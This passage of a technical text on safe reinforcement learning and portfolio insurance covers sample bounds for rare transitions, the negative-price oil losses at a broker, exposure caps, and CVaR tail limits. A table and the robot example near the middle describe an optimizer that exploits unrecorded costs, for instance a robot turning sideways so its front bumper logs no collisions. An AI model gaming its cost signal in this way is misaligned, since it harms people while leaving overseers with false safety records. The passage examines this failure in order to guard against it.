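A transition with probability at least μ is absent from N samples with probability at most (1 − μ)^N, which is less than exp(−μN). With |S| states and |A| actions, there are at most 2|S|²|A| transitions to find, since each move can occur with or without damage. The chance of missing at least one is therefore at most 2|S|²|A| × exp(−μN). To keep it at or below δ, the number of samples for each state and action must satisfy

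N ≥ (1/μ) × log(2|S|²|A| / δ),

where log is the natural logarithm. (This δ is the chance of missing a transition, not the limit in a chance constraint.)

With 100 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 15.2. If μ is 0.001, the designer needs about 15,200 samples for each state-action pair, or 15.2 million in total. If μ is one in a million, those figures rise to 15.2 million and 15.2 billion. Dividing μ by 10 multiplies the sample size by 10, but dividing δ by 100 adds only about 30%.

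Castellano and colleagues call this efficient because the designer only has to detect transitions, not estimate their probabilities. They compare it with a known bound for learning a nearly optimal policy, which has 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) in place of 1/μ, where γ is the discount factor and ε is the allowed error in the policy's value. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that term is 100 million, while 1/μ is 1,000 for μ = 0.001.

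The data can't confirm that μ, the designer's assumed minimum transition probability, is right. Suppose μ is one in 1,000, but one transition has a probability of one in 100,000. The recommended 15,200 samples would miss that transition 86% of the time. If the samples come from a simulator, they will also never include anything its programmers left out, such as ice.

Costs that can take any value are harder still, because the designer can never see them all. McMahan and Zhu note that an agent learning with their approximate method needs a bound on the largest cost. The largest cost seen so far can't serve as that bound, because later costs can exceed it. Suppose an investor treats the worst of 2,910 past daily returns as the worst possible, as Hsieh's simulations did for US shares and bonds. If returns are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the chance that at least one of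 the next 252 days will be worse is 252/(2,910 + 252), or about 8%. Hsieh's data start in 2015, so they leave out the crash of October 1987.

### Losses that nobody records

A cost signal can miss a loss even after it has happened. On 20 April 2020, the main US crude oil futures contract settled at −$37.63 a barrel. The exchange had warned of negative prices since 3 April, but the CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) describes how one broker's price feed rejected them as errors, so customers couldn't see them or enter orders to sell. The system that valued accounts didn't receive them either, so it overstated the accounts of customers who had bought oil. It normally closed customers' positions when their collateral ran out, but it didn't close these. A customer who had paid $10 a barrel could have a recorded loss of at most $10 a barrel and a real loss of $47.63.

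The broker's collateral rule also relied on prices staying above zero. It required the lower of the normal deposit, $8,462.50 per contract, and the contract's full value. The full value is the most a buyer can lose if the price can't go below zero, so the rule calculated the worst case correctly, but over a price range that left out negative prices. The required deposit fell toward zero with the price, and customers could open more than three times as many contracts as usual. At $2.50 a barrel, a 1,000-barrel contract needed a deposit of $2,500, but a customer who bought at that price had lost $40,130 by settlement. The broker put the affected customers' losses at more than $82.57 million and compensated them.

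An optimizer can make unrecorded losses much more common. Suppose there is a sixth option, F, with a reward of 9, a recorded cost of zero and an unrecorded cost of 1,000 on every run. The table shows what the agent chooses under each limit.

| Limit | Choice | Reward | Mean recorded cost | Mean true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | E | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 5% chance constraint | D | 10 | 10 | 10 |
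| CVaR at α = 0.1 | F | 9 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Hard bound | F | 9 | 0 | 1,000 |

Option F satisfies all four limits, but the agent chooses it only when the limit is strict enough to exclude D and E. Tightening the limit on recorded cost therefore raises the true mean cost from 10 to 1,000. The same could happen with a robot that detects collisions only at its front bumper. Penalizing recorded collisions more heavily would give the robot a stronger incentive to turn sideways before it hits something.

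More data from the same sensor would not reveal the problem. The designer needs a check that is not used in training, such as inspecting random runs by hand. Inspecting 300 runs has a 95% chance of finding a harm that occurs in 1% of them, so this works well for harms that training has made common, but it would probably miss a harm that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

### Assuming a wider support

The most direct remedy is to include worse outcomes in the model. If the investor assumes a worst daily fall of 25% instead of 10%, the largest safe multiple drops from 10 to 4. In the earlier two-period example, this lowers the best expected final wealth from 106.88 to 103.02, cutting the expected gain by more than half.

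The cost can be much smaller for an investor who wants the highest long-run growth. The next table uses the earlier lognormal example, in which the asset returns 8% a year more than cash, its volatility is 20%, and the drawdown limit is 20%.

| Assumed worst fall between trades | Largest safe multiple | Best multiple | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 25% | 4 | 2 | 1.6% |
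| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.2% |

Allowing for a sudden fall of 50% does not reduce this investor's growth rate, because the investor would never hold more than twice the cushion anyway. Allowing for a total loss reduces the growth rate by a quarter.

Agents that can't scale their actions may lose far more reward, since one additional outcome can rule out an action entirely. Reducing the budget is not a good substitute because, as shown earlier, even a small reduction can eliminate most of the reward, and a margin protects only against losses slightly above the assumed ones. To cover option B's loss of 400, the designer would have needed a margin of 375, which is 15 times the budget.

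### Capping exposure

An exposure cap limits how much the agent can put at risk, without any forecast of returns. If an investor never holds more in shares than the cushion, which is the wealth above the floor, even a fall to zero leaves wealth at or above the floor. This assumes that a share can't lose more than its full value. The law makes that true for shareholders, but it is false for futures, since oil futures have traded below zero.

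Capping a robot's speed also limits the energy it can bring to a collision. A 50 kg robot has 25 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and 100 joules at 2, so halving its top speed cuts the maximum energy by three quarters. A motor that can't turn any faster enforces this limit even if the software fails. However, limiting the energy doesn't put the same limit on harm, because a gentle push can still injure someone at the top of a staircase.

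A cap must apply before the agent gets close to its floor. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) considers a rule that sells the whole risky holding shortly before wealth reaches the floor. The rule reduces only the risk from ordinary price movements, which was already close to zero. If the multiple is above 4, a sudden 25% fall takes wealth below the floor however large the cushion is, and the shortfall is largest when wealth is furthest above the floor.

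### Paying someone else to bear the loss

A contract can set the loss limit instead. Jessen's *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance* describes an arrangement in which a financial institution guarantees the floor. Cont and Tankov mention another, in which fund managers issued "crash notes". These paid buyers extra interest, but returned only part of their money if the underlying portfolio fell by more than, for example, 5%.

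Suppose the investor with a holding of 200 buys protection against the part of any daily fall beyond 10%. After a 25% fall, the investor loses 20 and the seller pays the other 30. Before subtracting the price of the protection, the investor's wealth is 80, which is the floor.

The guarantee now depends on the seller's ability to pay, which is most doubtful in a crash. Carlson reports that on 20 October 1987, two members of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearinghouse had not received payments due by noon. False rumours that the exchange was insolvent deterred some investors from trading. A contract also protects only its holder. Insurance can repay a company whose robot injures someone, but it does not undo the injury.

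### Adding a tail limit

A designer can keep the hard bound for known outcomes and add a CVaR limit that allows for unknown ones, for example by reserving a small probability for a large loss that the model doesn't list. Suppose the designer reserves 0.1% for a loss of M and uses a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1. Option B's CVaR is then (0.001 × M + 0.099 × 20) / 0.1, which exceeds the limit if M is above 520. With M = 1,000, its CVaR is 29.8, so the agent takes option A, whose CVaR is 10.

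The hard bound excludes option C, which the CVaR limit would allow despite its known loss of 1,000. The CVaR limit accounts for losses that nobody has identified, which the hard bound treats as impossible. But the designer has to guess the probability and size of those losses, and the same probability can't sensibly apply to every action. An untested action should get a larger reserve than one the agent has taken a million times.

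Cont and Tankov combine the two limits similarly when choosing the multiple. The investor follows the cushion rule, which protects the floor against ordinary price movements, and chooses the multiple so that the probability of a jump taking the portfolio below the floor is acceptable. With their estimates for Microsoft, an investor who accepts a 5% risk of this over five years can use a multiple of about 5.3.

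### What to do after a breach

The designer must also decide what the agent does after it breaks the bound. The usual rule in portfolio insurance is to move everything into a safe asset. Colaneri, Mancinelli and Oliva (2024), in *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance*, simulated this rule on the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2013 with a multiple of 10. The portfolio fell through its floor in 2008 and missed the whole recovery that began in 2009.

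Colaneri and colleagues propose staying invested after a breach to give the portfolio a chance to recover. Their investor avoids risk while the portfolio is above the guaranteed amount but seeks it once the portfolio falls below. That may suit someone saving for a target, but it is dangerous for an agent whose model has just proved wrong, because the next loss may also be larger than the model allows.

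Alternatively, a person can investigate the breach and set a new floor. If the investor whose wealth fell from 100 to 50 starts again with a 20% limit, the new floor is 40. The investor can then benefit from a recovery, but may lose a total of 60% of the original peak even if the new support is correct.
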